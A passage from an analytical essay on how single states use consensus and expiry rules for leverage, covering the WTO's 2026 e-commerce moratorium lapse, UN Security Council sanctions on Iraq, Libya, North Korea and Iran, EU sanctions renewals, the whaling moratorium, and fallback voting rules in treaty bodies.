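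Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the United States also refused to settle for a short renewal, and small countries told Kanth that members could have extended the moratorium for another two years "without much noise". If they were right, the United States, which wanted the moratorium most, let it lapse when it could have renewed it on the old terms.

The lapse did not itself impose any tariffs, as Africanews' *WTO talks in Yaounde end in deadlock over e-commerce customs duties* (2026) points out. Each government would still have to decide to charge them, and the United States said that dozens of countries had already promised not to tax its digital transmissions. It therefore had less reason to keep making concessions every two years for the same promise.

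Brazil gave three reasons for its objection at the final session, according to Goh (2026), in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*. A five-year renewal would break with the practice of two-year renewals, members still had no definition of electronic transmissions, and a long moratorium would limit what developing countries could do about digital trade. All three reasons concerned the moratorium itself, but Brazil had also insisted on progress in the agriculture talks before it would move on e-commerce. Türkiye wanted results on agriculture and other subjects in return for any renewal longer than two years.

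By the test used earlier, a demand for farm concessions comes close to hostage-taking, since farm subsidies are irrelevant to whether governments should tax downloads. Brazil's offer of four years counts against that reading, at least if it came without a demand on agriculture, and the Reuters report mentions only the review. Brazil probably had a real objection to a long term and also hoped to win concessions for dropping it.

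Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director, told Reuters that Brazil's attempt failed because the United States no longer cared enough about the WTO. In the past, he said, the Americans "would have swallowed hard and taken a hit". Brazil's leverage had depended on the other side fearing a lapse.

### India's part

Accounts of India's position conflict. They include the Indian law firm ELP's bulletin *WTO Ministerial Conference 14 29th March 2026 Day 4* (2026) and a Business Standard article published three months later. The Week's *Extension WTO e-comm duty moratorium for longer period to give certainty* (2026) quotes India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, a few days after the conference.

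| Account | India's position on the e-commerce moratorium |
|---|---|
| The Wire | Opposed a long or permanent extension |
| Down To Earth | Opposed any extension, then signalled that it might compromise |
| ELP | Opposed a long extension, but might allow two years |
| The Week | Wanted a somewhat longer period than usual, and the same period for the TRIPS moratorium |
| Business Standard | Supported an extension to 2030 if members aligned it with the TRIPS talks |
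| Kanth | Accepted four years under American pressure |

Some of these accounts may describe different days. India most likely arrived opposed to a permanent moratorium and ended up willing to accept one lasting several years, provided that the TRIPS moratorium lasted as long. The American press release fits this, because it names only Brazil and Türkiye as blockers. Goyal's words are the best evidence of India's final position, though a minister explaining a failed conference has a reason to sound flexible.

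However, India's condition had not been met. Colombia, Bangladesh and India pressed to link the two moratoria, and Colombia proposed extending the TRIPS one for three to six months while talks continued. Goh reports that two members would not agree, and Kanth's sources identify them as the United States and Switzerland. So India might have blocked the e-commerce extension even if Brazil and Türkiye had given way.

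Members disagree about what the lapse of the TRIPS moratorium means. South Centre argues that non-violation complaints remain unavailable, because the TRIPS agreement requires ministers to adopt rules for them by consensus first. The opposite reading is that the agreement excluded such complaints only for its first five years, so they became available once the moratorium ended. Each side can think the default favours it, so neither has much reason to settle.

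### What fell with the moratorium

Ministers had nearly agreed on a plan for reforming the WTO. The draft, printed in full in *Trade* (Kanth, 2026), provided for regular progress reports and for recommendations to the next ministerial conference. If the General Council could not agree on people to lead the talks, its chair would appoint them.

But according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, adoption of the plan depended on a deal about digital duties, and no deal was reached. Ministers also failed to adopt a decision that would have let the least developed countries keep special treatment under WTO agreements for longer after they outgrow that status.

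Participants from Africa, Asia and South America blamed the United States for tying everything to the moratorium on digital tariffs. According to Goh, the United States apparently told African governments it would extend their trade preferences only if they accepted a permanent moratorium. If the United States had no objection to the decision for the poorest countries and held it back to win the moratorium, that was hostage-taking in the strict sense. The evidence is thin, because the participants spoke anonymously and both Goh and Kanth wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often criticises American trade policy. In its press release, the United States presents the reform plan as its own initiative and blames other members for the plan's failure.

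*After Yaoundé* (2026), from the German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS), argues that the moratorium was only a proxy for a wider unwillingness to compromise. That may well be right about the governments' mood, but the expiry date still determined what they fought over and when. It fell just after the conference, by which time most ministers had gone home. Cameroon told members in September that ministers generally leave after two days, before the decisions begin, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026).

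Ministers sent the unfinished drafts to the General Council in Geneva, where Goyal expected a settlement within a month or two. The moratorium was still lapsed in early October, when a two-day Council meeting ended without concrete decisions on it or on reform, McLoone (2026) reported for Law360. Reform talks had nevertheless resumed, with new facilitators from June. Small delegations complained in October that there were too many meetings, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States objected to the director-general's role in a separate e-commerce agreement among 67 members. On 30 November the director-general told members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next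 Ministerial* (2026).

### Mandates at the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council decides by vote, not by consensus. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of these five can let a renewal pass by abstaining.

In July 2014 the Council allowed UN aid convoys to enter Syria from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's permission. Russia increasingly insisted that aid should go through Damascus, and the mandate shrank.

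| Date | Border crossings | Length of mandate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 4 | 180 days |
| December 2014 to December 2018 | 4 | About a year at each renewal |
| January 2020 | 2 | Six months |
| July 2020 | 1 | One year |
| July 2021 | 1 | Six months, then six more |
| July 2022 and January 2023 | 1 | Six months each |
| July 2023 | None | Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal |

The governments that wanted the convoys accepted each cut because they would otherwise have lost the whole mandate within days, and at the next renewal they had to start from the smaller mandate. In July 2023 the dispute was about the length of the renewal, as it would be in Yaoundé. Russia proposed six months, which would have put the next renewal in midwinter, but only China voted with it. Syria then gave the UN permission to use the last crossing, so convoys could continue on the Syrian government's terms. Russia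 had argued for that arrangement all along, so its objection was largely on the merits, but the expiry date allowed it to get its way in stages.

Russia used a different approach with North Korea. A panel of experts had monitored UN sanctions on the country since 2009, under a mandate that the Security Council renewed every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions had no expiry date, so they remained in force.

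Russia had asked for the sanctions themselves to need annual renewal, which would have let it end them by veto too. This was open linkage, since the panel existed to monitor those sanctions. But Russia also stood to gain from the panel's closure, because the panel's experts were looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. The Council had set an end date for the panel but not for the sanctions, so one veto could remove the panel and leave the sanctions in place but harder to enforce.

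### The EU's six-month sanctions

From 2014, EU governments renewed their economic sanctions on Russia every six months, and any one of them could have ended the sanctions by voting against renewal. Hungary repeatedly used renewal dates to win concessions. In January 2025 it withheld consent until the European Commission gave assurances about energy supplies. That March, other governments took several people off a separate sanctions list so that Hungary would agree to renew it.

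These were small concessions, and the sanctions survived every renewal in that period. Hungary depended on the other members for money and much else, so it probably had more to lose from letting the sanctions lapse than from giving way.

The stakes rose in late 2025, when the EU was considering a loan to Ukraine backed by frozen assets of Russia's central bank. About €210 billion of these assets was in the EU, and one government's refusal at the next renewal could have released it. In December the governments used an emergency economic power in the EU treaties to keep the assets immobilised without six-monthly renewals. This needed only a qualified majority, so Hungary and Slovakia could not block it by voting against it. Hungary called the move unlawful because foreign policy decisions normally require unanimity. The move also made the temporary freeze open-ended, which raises the separate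 problem of who can agree to end it.

### Why states still choose them

Expiry dates make it easier to reach a first agreement. Suppose a government fears that a measure will cost it 3 a year. Agreeing to it for two years puts 6 at risk, while agreeing for 20 years puts 60 at risk. It might accept the short version out of goodwill and refuse the long one at any price the others would pay. Members adopted the e-commerce moratorium as a temporary measure when hardly anyone knew what digital trade would become, and many of them might have refused a permanent ban. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term too, but its drafters provided for a majority vote at the end of it.)

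An expiry date can also make governments reconsider their positions. Three months after the moratorium lapsed, Business Standard reported that a study by ICRIER, an Indian think tank, urged India to revisit its position. India had exported an estimated $328 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, and the study argued that the gains from those exports now outweighed the possible loss of tariff revenue. India would have had less reason to weigh those gains against the lost revenue if the moratorium had been permanent.

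The record on review is otherwise poor. In 28 years of renewals, members never settled what they were exempting from duty. The 2024 decision also gave the moratorium and the work programme for studying such questions the same expiry date, so both lapsed together.

The WTO's 2022 agreement on fisheries subsidies bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing depleted stocks, but members could not agree on subsidies that help fleets grow too large. They therefore included a sunset clause, which ends the agreement four years after its entry into force unless members adopt further rules or the General Council decides otherwise. The agreement entered into force in September 2025, so the deadline is September 2029.

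The clause may be having some effect. In November 2026 the British ambassador said that the risk of losing the existing agreement "adds additional urgency" to the talks, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Statement for Trade Negotiations Committee* (2026). The chair of the talks hopes to start negotiating a text early in 2027. But the threat puts pressure only on members that value the agreement. India has asked for a 25-year transition period for developing countries, and a member that wants such terms can refuse both the new rules and a decision to save the old ones. The next ministerial conference, due in 2028, is probably the last before the deadline.

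## What happens when an open-ended measure can be lifted only by agreement?

A measure without an end date needs no renewal, so a state that dislikes it cannot end it by withholding consent. The states that want to keep it have the leverage, because they can block a decision to lift it. The measure may then stay in force after most of the states that adopted it have stopped supporting it.

### The reverse veto

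An open-ended UN Security Council resolution normally stays in force until the Council adopts another to end it, and any permanent member can veto the second resolution (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*). David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this power a "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy.

The default now favours the states that are content with the restriction, as it would in an AI halt without an end date, because they can do nothing while the states that want relief have to win a new vote. In the earlier worked example, a blocker that would gain 2 from a decision could expect 44 in return for its consent. If the decision would instead leave it 10 worse off, because it likes the restriction, it could expect 50. If it valued the restriction at more than 90, the others could not offer enough to get its consent.

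States sometimes want this protection. Russia ended the UN's sanctions on Mali in August 2023 by blocking their renewal, according to Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*. Russia cannot end the sanctions on North Korea this way, because they are open-ended. China objected in April 2024 that these sanctions should not be "carved in stone", according to Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* (2024). But the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them.

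Sometimes nobody objects and the measure is lifted, as when the Security Council removed Syria's interim president from a sanctions list in November 2025 (Lennon 2025, *Security Council lifts terror-related sanctions on Syrian President*). But Galbraith notes that members can be wary of adopting a resolution because it is difficult to undo.

### Iraq's changing conditions

The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. In April 1991, after the war, it set out in resolution 687 how the bans might end. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraq's exports, mainly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had given up its banned weapons. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices", including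 its compliance with all relevant resolutions.

The drafters apparently made the test for oil narrower to give Iraq an incentive to disarm, according to a study quoted by CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions. By 1994, however, the United States and Britain were insisting on compliance with "all relevant resolutions" before any easing. According to MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995), France thought Iraq had to comply only with resolutions adopted under the part of the UN Charter that deals with threats to peace. In France's view, that left out resolution 688, which demanded an end to the repression of Iraqi civilians.

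American officials stressed different conditions for lifting the sanctions on Iraq over time. In January 1995 Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the UN, mentioned the return of Kuwaiti weapons and equipment. In March 1997, as secretary of state, she rejected the idea that disarmament should be enough. She said Iraq had to prove its "peaceful intentions", and that the evidence was "overwhelming" that Saddam Hussein's would never be peaceful (*Iraq Sanctions*, a compilation by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, quotes both statements). Because she expected Iraq never to meet this condition, it amounted to a refusal. In February 1998 her spokesman said the United States would block any easing even if Iraq honoured a new inspection agreement. He mentioned 600 missing Kuwaitis and called an end to the sanctions "a long way off" (Los Angeles Times, *Albright Says Iraq Deal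 Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*).

Iraq protested in the *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1997) that Albright's position contradicted paragraph 22. Iraq was right about the conditions, but the paragraph also required the Council to agree that Iraq had met them, and any permanent member could refuse to agree.

The reverse veto only partly explains why the sanctions on Iraq lasted, because Iraq also obstructed the weapons inspectors. In September 1998 the Council voted unanimously to suspend its sanctions reviews until Iraq cooperated (Clinton 1998, *Statement on the United Nations Security Council Vote on Iraq*), so a majority rule would probably not have ended the sanctions that year. But a government has less reason to cooperate if it hears that disarming will not bring relief. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly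 destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

In December 1999 the Council offered to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors, but Iraq refused. Each renewal would have needed another decision, so a permanent member could have ended the relief with a veto. GICJ's *Iraq twelve years of sanctions justified punishment or illegal treatment* objects that the requirement to cooperate "in all respects" left compliance to political judgement.

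After the invasion of March 2003, the two sides reversed their positions. The United States wanted the sanctions lifted so that Iraq could sell oil freely. Russia replied that inspectors first had to confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons, as the resolutions required. The Council ended most of the sanctions on 22 May by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent.

For most of those 13 years the United States objected on the merits, since it preferred an Iraq under sanctions to a recovering Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Iraq could not have won US consent by conceding on another subject. Russia's brief resistance in 2003 looks more like leverage, because Russia had argued for years that the sanctions should end.

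### France and the Libya sanctions

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. A year later another bomb destroyed a French airliner, UTA flight 772, over Niger and killed 170. The Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, and added more in 1993, because Libya had not cooperated with the two investigations. It suspended the sanctions in 1999 after Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, but lifting them required a new resolution.

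In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay up to $10 million per Lockerbie victim, or $2.7 billion in all. It had settled the UTA case in 1999 for about $33 million, or less than $200,000 per victim.

On 13 August the French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, spoke separately by telephone with his British and American counterparts. American officials said France had threatened to veto lifting the sanctions unless Libya paid the UTA families more. "They are holding the deal hostage," one told reporters, according to the Taipei Times (2003). The French foreign ministry would not discuss a veto, but said the UTA families should receive as much as the Lockerbie families.

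| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2003 | France threatens a veto minutes before the vote, and the Council postpones it by 15 votes to none |
| 10–11 September | The UTA families and Libya reach an agreement without announcing a sum, and France drops its threat |
| 12 September | The Council adopts resolution 1506 by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining |
| 9 January 2004 | Libya agrees to pay $170 million, or $1 million for each UTA victim |

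This is the clearest case of a state holding the lifting of a measure hostage, because there is good evidence on both parts of the earlier test. France would plainly have accepted the decision if the other matter were settled. The United Nations' *Security Council Lifts Sanctions Imposed on Libya After Terrorist Bombings* (2003) reports that France's ambassador told the Council the families' agreement had allowed France not to oppose the resolution. The draft was the same one France had threatened to veto three days earlier.

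The conditions for lifting the sanctions also did not include more money for the UTA families. In 1991 France had asked Libya for evidence, witnesses and help for the French magistrate. Britain and the United States had asked for compensation, but only for Lockerbie. Russia told the Council that Libya had given the French courts the information they needed. Pakistan sympathised with France but thought compensation was a matter for other UN bodies.

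France had a better claim than a state that blocks a budget over an unrelated lawsuit. The sanctions concerned both bombings, and it is hard to justify giving the UTA families a fiftieth as much compensation. But France had accepted the lower settlement four years earlier and demanded more only when Libya needed its consent.

France's leverage came mostly from the Lockerbie settlement. The UN had suspended its sanctions four years earlier, so lifting them would have little practical effect, as Deseret News' *U.N. is lifting sanctions on Libya* pointed out. But the lawyers had tied the first $4 million for each Lockerbie victim to the Council's vote, so a delay would hold up nearly $1.1 billion in payments.

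The families ended up with about five times the 1999 settlement but only a tenth of the Lockerbie amount. France had also let the resolution through before Libya agreed on a sum. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Abstains as U.N. Lifts Libya Sanctions* (2003) says that France abstained to keep up the pressure, but an abstention could not block the resolution. Zawya (2004) reports that Libyan negotiators went on haggling until after Christmas and that France had come to see blocking as counterproductive. Libya was trying to repair its relations with the West and might have paid something anyway, but it is hard to see why it would have reopened a settled claim without the threat of a veto.

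### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission has kept a moratorium on commercial whaling in place for more than 40 years without giving any member a veto. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast for and against, so a little over a quarter of those votes can keep the moratorium in force.

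The 1982 decision required the Commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider other catch limits. It included no provision for what would happen if members could not agree. The Commission's scientists devised a cautious method for calculating sustainable catches, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. Members never agreed on the inspection rules meant to accompany it, and the limits stayed at zero.

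In 2006 the Commission passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. This had no effect on the catch limits, because a bare majority could not change them. In 2018 Japan proposed a way to resume commercial whaling, which needed 51 votes but received 27, with 41 against. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

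Supporters of the moratorium mostly object to whaling itself, so a whaling state could offer them little. The voting rule also makes it hard for one supporter to trade its consent for concessions. In 2018 Japan would have had to win over 24 of its opponents, and no single one could have delivered the result. States that wanted to hunt also had ways to avoid the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it in time, so it was not bound, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

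Something close to hostage-taking did occur in the Commission in 2002, over a different decision. Japan and its allies blocked the renewal of a quota that let indigenous people in Alaska and Russia hunt bowhead whales. Japan said it was protesting a double standard, because the United States supported this hunt but opposed a quota for Japanese coastal villages. Members approved the bowhead quota at a special meeting five months later. Japan's side could threaten that quota by voting no because it had an expiry date, which the moratorium did not.

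### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The negotiators foresaw that Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they designed a procedure, known as snapback, that would restore the old ones unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

Under resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council. The deal also provided for a dispute procedure of up to 35 days before notification.

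| Design | If the Council adopts nothing | What one permanent member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions with an end date | They end | End them by blocking renewal |
| Open-ended sanctions | They continue | Keep them by blocking their removal |
| Snapback, once a state has triggered it | Lifted sanctions return | Restore them by blocking continued relief |

Galbraith calls such a clause a "trigger termination" because it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Its effect depends on who can trigger the termination, what standard they must apply and how long the process takes. Resolution 2231 set a very low threshold: one state's belief was enough. Galbraith thinks this was only just lawful and worth its drawbacks in Iran's case, but would prefer higher thresholds in most resolutions. Caron had proposed a different mechanism, in which a supermajority of the Council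 could end a measure over a permanent member's objection.

The United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. The negotiators had not made clear whether a state that left the deal could still trigger the snapback.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They had offered to wait if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Those demands all concerned the nuclear programme, so this was open linkage. Galbraith had expected states to use such triggers rarely, but this one would expire on 18 October, and the three governments would lose it if they waited too long.

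On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision for six months failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the following night, New York time.

Neither proposal came close to nine votes, so the Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. But under the usual procedure, the European governments would have had to propose new sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed them.

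Russia and China argued that the notification was invalid because the Europeans had broken their commitments under the deal and had not properly completed the dispute procedure. With Iran, they declared in October that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. The snapback took away their power to block the sanctions, but the UN still depended on them for enforcement, and states will not enforce sanctions that they deny are in force.

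### Conditions, judges and the need for a decision

| Case | Written conditions | Who judged them | Who needed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Yes, with different tests for imports and exports | The Council, subject to veto | States seeking relief |
| Libya | Yes, and the Council's president said Libya had met them | The Council, subject to veto | States seeking relief |
| Whaling | No, only a duty to review | Three-quarters of votes cast | States seeking to hunt |
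| Iran snapback | "Significant non-performance" | Any state in the deal | States seeking to keep relief |

Clear conditions help outsiders recognise hostage-taking, but they did not prevent it in Libya's case. Britain, which held the Council's presidency, said on 9 September that Libya had done what the Council asked, yet France could still threaten a veto. Iraq's conditions on weapons were clear, but the United States could add to them in practice by refusing to agree that Iraq had met them.

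The Council has sometimes let someone without a veto decide when sanctions end. In 1995 it provided that certain sanctions would end a fixed time after the secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it promised to end some sanctions on the Taliban once the secretary-general reported that they had surrendered Osama bin Laden to a country where he faced charges. Under the Iran resolution, the original relief likewise began when the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps.

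This works best when the condition is easy to check. Anyone can see whether three governments have signed a treaty, but inspectors may argue for years about whether a country has destroyed every weapon. The official who makes the report would also come under pressure from both sides. A permanent member that wants to keep its leverage can refuse to adopt such a clause.

The Council used both methods with its Libya sanctions. In 1998 it decided to suspend them as soon as the secretary-general reported that the Lockerbie suspects had arrived in the Netherlands for trial and that Libya had satisfied the French magistrate. He did so in April 1999, and the suspension took effect without another vote. Four years later, when the Council had to vote on lifting the sanctions for good, France threatened a veto.

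## Does a fallback vote stop one state from blocking?

No majority of the Security Council could have overridden a French veto on Libya. Many consensus bodies have less strict rules that require members to seek consensus first but allow a vote if that fails. This fallback vote should remove a lone blocker's leverage, because the others no longer need its consent, but members seldom call one. A state that expects them not to can hold out as if the rule did not exist.

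### The rules on paper

| Body | What must happen before a vote | Majority needed on matters of substance |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conferences | Members exhaust all efforts at consensus, then wait 48 hours | Two-thirds of votes cast, including a majority of the states taking part |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, conference of member states | Consensus proves unattainable, then members wait 24 hours | Two-thirds of votes cast |
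| Arms Trade Treaty conferences | All efforts at consensus fail | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Nuclear ban treaty meetings | The president finds that efforts are exhausted, or that the session is running out of time | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| WTO | Members cannot reach consensus | A simple majority for ordinary decisions, more for waivers and amendments |
| Climate convention | Members never adopted the voting rule | None for ordinary decisions |

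Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so a small group of states can carry a decision if enough others abstain. In April 2002 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove the head of its organisation. The 48 were 87% of the votes cast but less than half of the 98 states taking part, so the motion would have failed under the NPT rule.

The rules also differ on who decides what counts as substance. At NPT conferences, a simple majority can settle procedural questions at once. The president rules on which questions are procedural, and a majority can overturn that ruling on appeal. A dispute over chairs and timetables like the one in the Conference on Disarmament could therefore end in an afternoon. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a disputed question counts as substance unless two-thirds decide otherwise.

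A majority rule can still contain a veto. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) quotes the NPT's amendment clause, which requires a majority that includes all the treaty's nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the WTO, the fallback vote does not cover some of the decisions that members most want to unblock. The body that appoints appeals judges can act only by consensus, so Colombia and its 131 partners cannot call a vote there.

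### When states have voted

From 2015 to 2017 a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The team closed after Russia vetoed renewing its mandate in the Security Council. The OPCW's own inspectors could establish that an attack had happened but had no mandate to name the attacker. In June 2018 Britain proposed giving the organisation that power, and its members approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24 over the objections of Russia, Syria and Iran.

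The losing side could not stop the decision from taking effect. Members approved the money that November by 99 votes to 27. In April 2020 the new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. A year later members voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

Less was at stake at the 2018 small arms conference, which adopted its final document by 98 votes to none. Two states objected to paragraphs on ammunition, and the United States asked for separate votes on them, but the paragraphs stayed in. An earlier conference, in 2006, had ended without a vote after members failed to agree on civilian gun ownership and transfers to armed groups. Ebo and Prizeman report that members have returned to consensus since 2018. That could mean that objectors now expect to lose a vote, or that the majority has gone back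 to accommodating them.

In July 2022 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, held votes at the request of the United States after Russia opposed technical assistance for Ukraine. According to the legal scholar Sean Flynn, other governments saw a chance to advance two draft treaties that had been stuck for years. Developing countries wanted a conference to conclude a treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge, and richer countries wanted one for a treaty on industrial designs. The two groups agreed to support each other's conference and to ask their allies to do the same.

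The United States opposed the conferences but abstained rather than vote against them, and members concluded both treaties in 2024. Flynn credits the threat of a vote. (He gives WIPO's general rule as a simple majority, but its founding convention requires two-thirds of votes cast in its General Assembly.) The bargain used linkage differently from the cases in Geneva and Vienna. Under consensus, states use linkage to win over the state that objects, but here they used it to gather enough votes that the objection could not block the conferences.

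In all three bodies, the majority could act on the decision without the dissenters. The OPCW could hire investigators, WIPO could hold a conference, and the small arms document was voluntary.

### The NPT review conference of 2026

Parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. They have never used the fallback vote to adopt a decision. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement, and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say who had blocked it.

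The sharpest dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran and that Iran refused to accept it. Iran also wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Both states objected on the merits, but they wanted opposite things, so Viet could not satisfy one without losing the other.

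Even without a vote, Viet could have forced any objector to block the draft in public on the last day. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that a president can do this by formally putting a draft forward. Viet decided not to. He told reporters that he had seen there was no consensus, so nobody had blocked it, and that he had wanted to remain neutral.

A vote was hardly possible by then. Viet issued his final draft at midnight, as the last day began. To hold a vote by that evening, he would have had to start the 48-hour wait on Wednesday. VCDNP (2023), a guide from a Vienna research centre, describes submission on the last day as normal, so the usual timetable leaves no time for the vote the rules allow unless the conference runs over.

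To seek consensus, Viet had already dropped the draft's paragraphs on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries and on North Korea, and weakened a requirement for nuclear-weapon states to present reports on their own conduct. By the end, Elbahtimy writes, many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to whether the text passed. The Arms Control Association counted 130 states at the conference, so a vote would have needed at least 66 in favour, and 87 if every state voted yes or no. It isn't obvious that this draft would have got that many.

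A vote would also have settled little beyond the text. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the outcome to deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. But *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. A majority could have outvoted Iran or the United States over one sentence, but these divisions would have remained.

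NPT review conferences are now so used to deciding by consensus that people mistake the habit for the rule. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) says that a final document "requires unanimous approval". Diplomats act as though it did, even on lesser questions. When the Netherlands and others proposed holding the next review conference a year early, in 2030, Elbahtimy assumed that they needed consensus. A president could well have ruled that the date was a procedural matter, which a simple majority can decide.

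### Disputes over whether a vote exists at all

States that expect to be outvoted have a reason to fight a voting rule before anyone can use it. When members of the UN climate convention began meeting in 1995, one option in their draft voting rule was a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected. At each conference since, members have applied all the draft rules of procedure except the one on voting.

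The climate convention allows members to adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to add a general voting rule to the treaty. Members discussed the idea for years but did not adopt it.

Without a fallback vote, chairs can disagree about what consensus means. In Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the main climate agreement, and the Mexican president of the conference declared it adopted anyway, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. In 2013, when three states objected in the arms trade negotiations, the president ruled that there was no consensus. A chair who ignores an objection gets the same result as a majority vote, but without a count or an agreed threshold, and the next chair may not dare to do the same.

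Negotiators on a treaty to end plastic pollution have also fought over a fallback vote. Their draft rules, which the negotiating committee applied provisionally, allowed a two-thirds vote once efforts at consensus were exhausted. At the committee's second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected to the voting rule, and the argument took up about two of the five days. The committee ended the argument with a statement that members disagreed about the rule. Nobody called a vote at the later talks in Busan in 2024 or Geneva in 2025, and both closed without a treaty.

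More than 100 countries in Busan backed a proposal for a global target to reduce plastic production. About 175 states were in the talks, so a two-thirds majority would have required 117 votes if all of them voted, and supporters might have lost. Even if they had won, the target would have bound only the states that later joined the treaty, and large plastic producers could have stayed out.

Even states that accept voting may disagree about who casts the votes. Schouten and colleagues describe disputes over the European Union, whose single delegate can cast up to 27 votes under some treaties, even if the member governments are absent. In talks on a pandemic agreement, EU negotiators threatened to walk out if the treaty counted only the votes of parties present.

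### Why members leave the vote unused

Governments worry that using a majority vote sets a precedent. A state in the majority this year may be in the minority next year, and it may value its ability to object more than the decision at hand. Governments have some reason to worry, since the OPCW's vote of June 2018 led to several more. States that do use a majority vote often say the case is exceptional, as Australia and Russia did when supporters took the test-ban treaty to the General Assembly.

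Some decisions also achieve little without the cooperation of the state that opposes them. Ebo and Prizeman point out that a review document on nuclear disarmament could be impossible to carry out if the nuclear-weapon states rejected it. Most NPT members think a document adopted by vote would be politically weak. Russia's foreign ministry did not consider even the absence of a document in 2026 a tragedy, according to РИА Новости's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026).

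No rule defines when members have "exhausted" their efforts at consensus, so the presiding officer has to decide. An objector can always propose another day of talks, and a presiding officer who refuses appears to take the majority's side. The nuclear ban treaty's rules address this by letting the president call a vote solely because the session is about to end, but its members still made every decision at their first three meetings by consensus.

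The earlier bargaining example, in which a blocker could expect 44 for consenting to a decision worth 90 to the others, helps show what these hesitations are worth to the blocker. Suppose the others could win a vote, but the bad feeling and the precedent would reduce the decision's value to them to 80. If they are certain to vote, the blocker can expect 5, half of what they save by avoiding the vote. If they will vote only with probability p, it can expect 44 − 39p. Where the decision needs the blocker's cooperation, a voted version might be worth only 40 to the others.

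| Chance that the others call a vote | Payment if a voted decision is worth 80 to them | Payment if it is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 44 |
| 10% | 40.1 | 42.1 |
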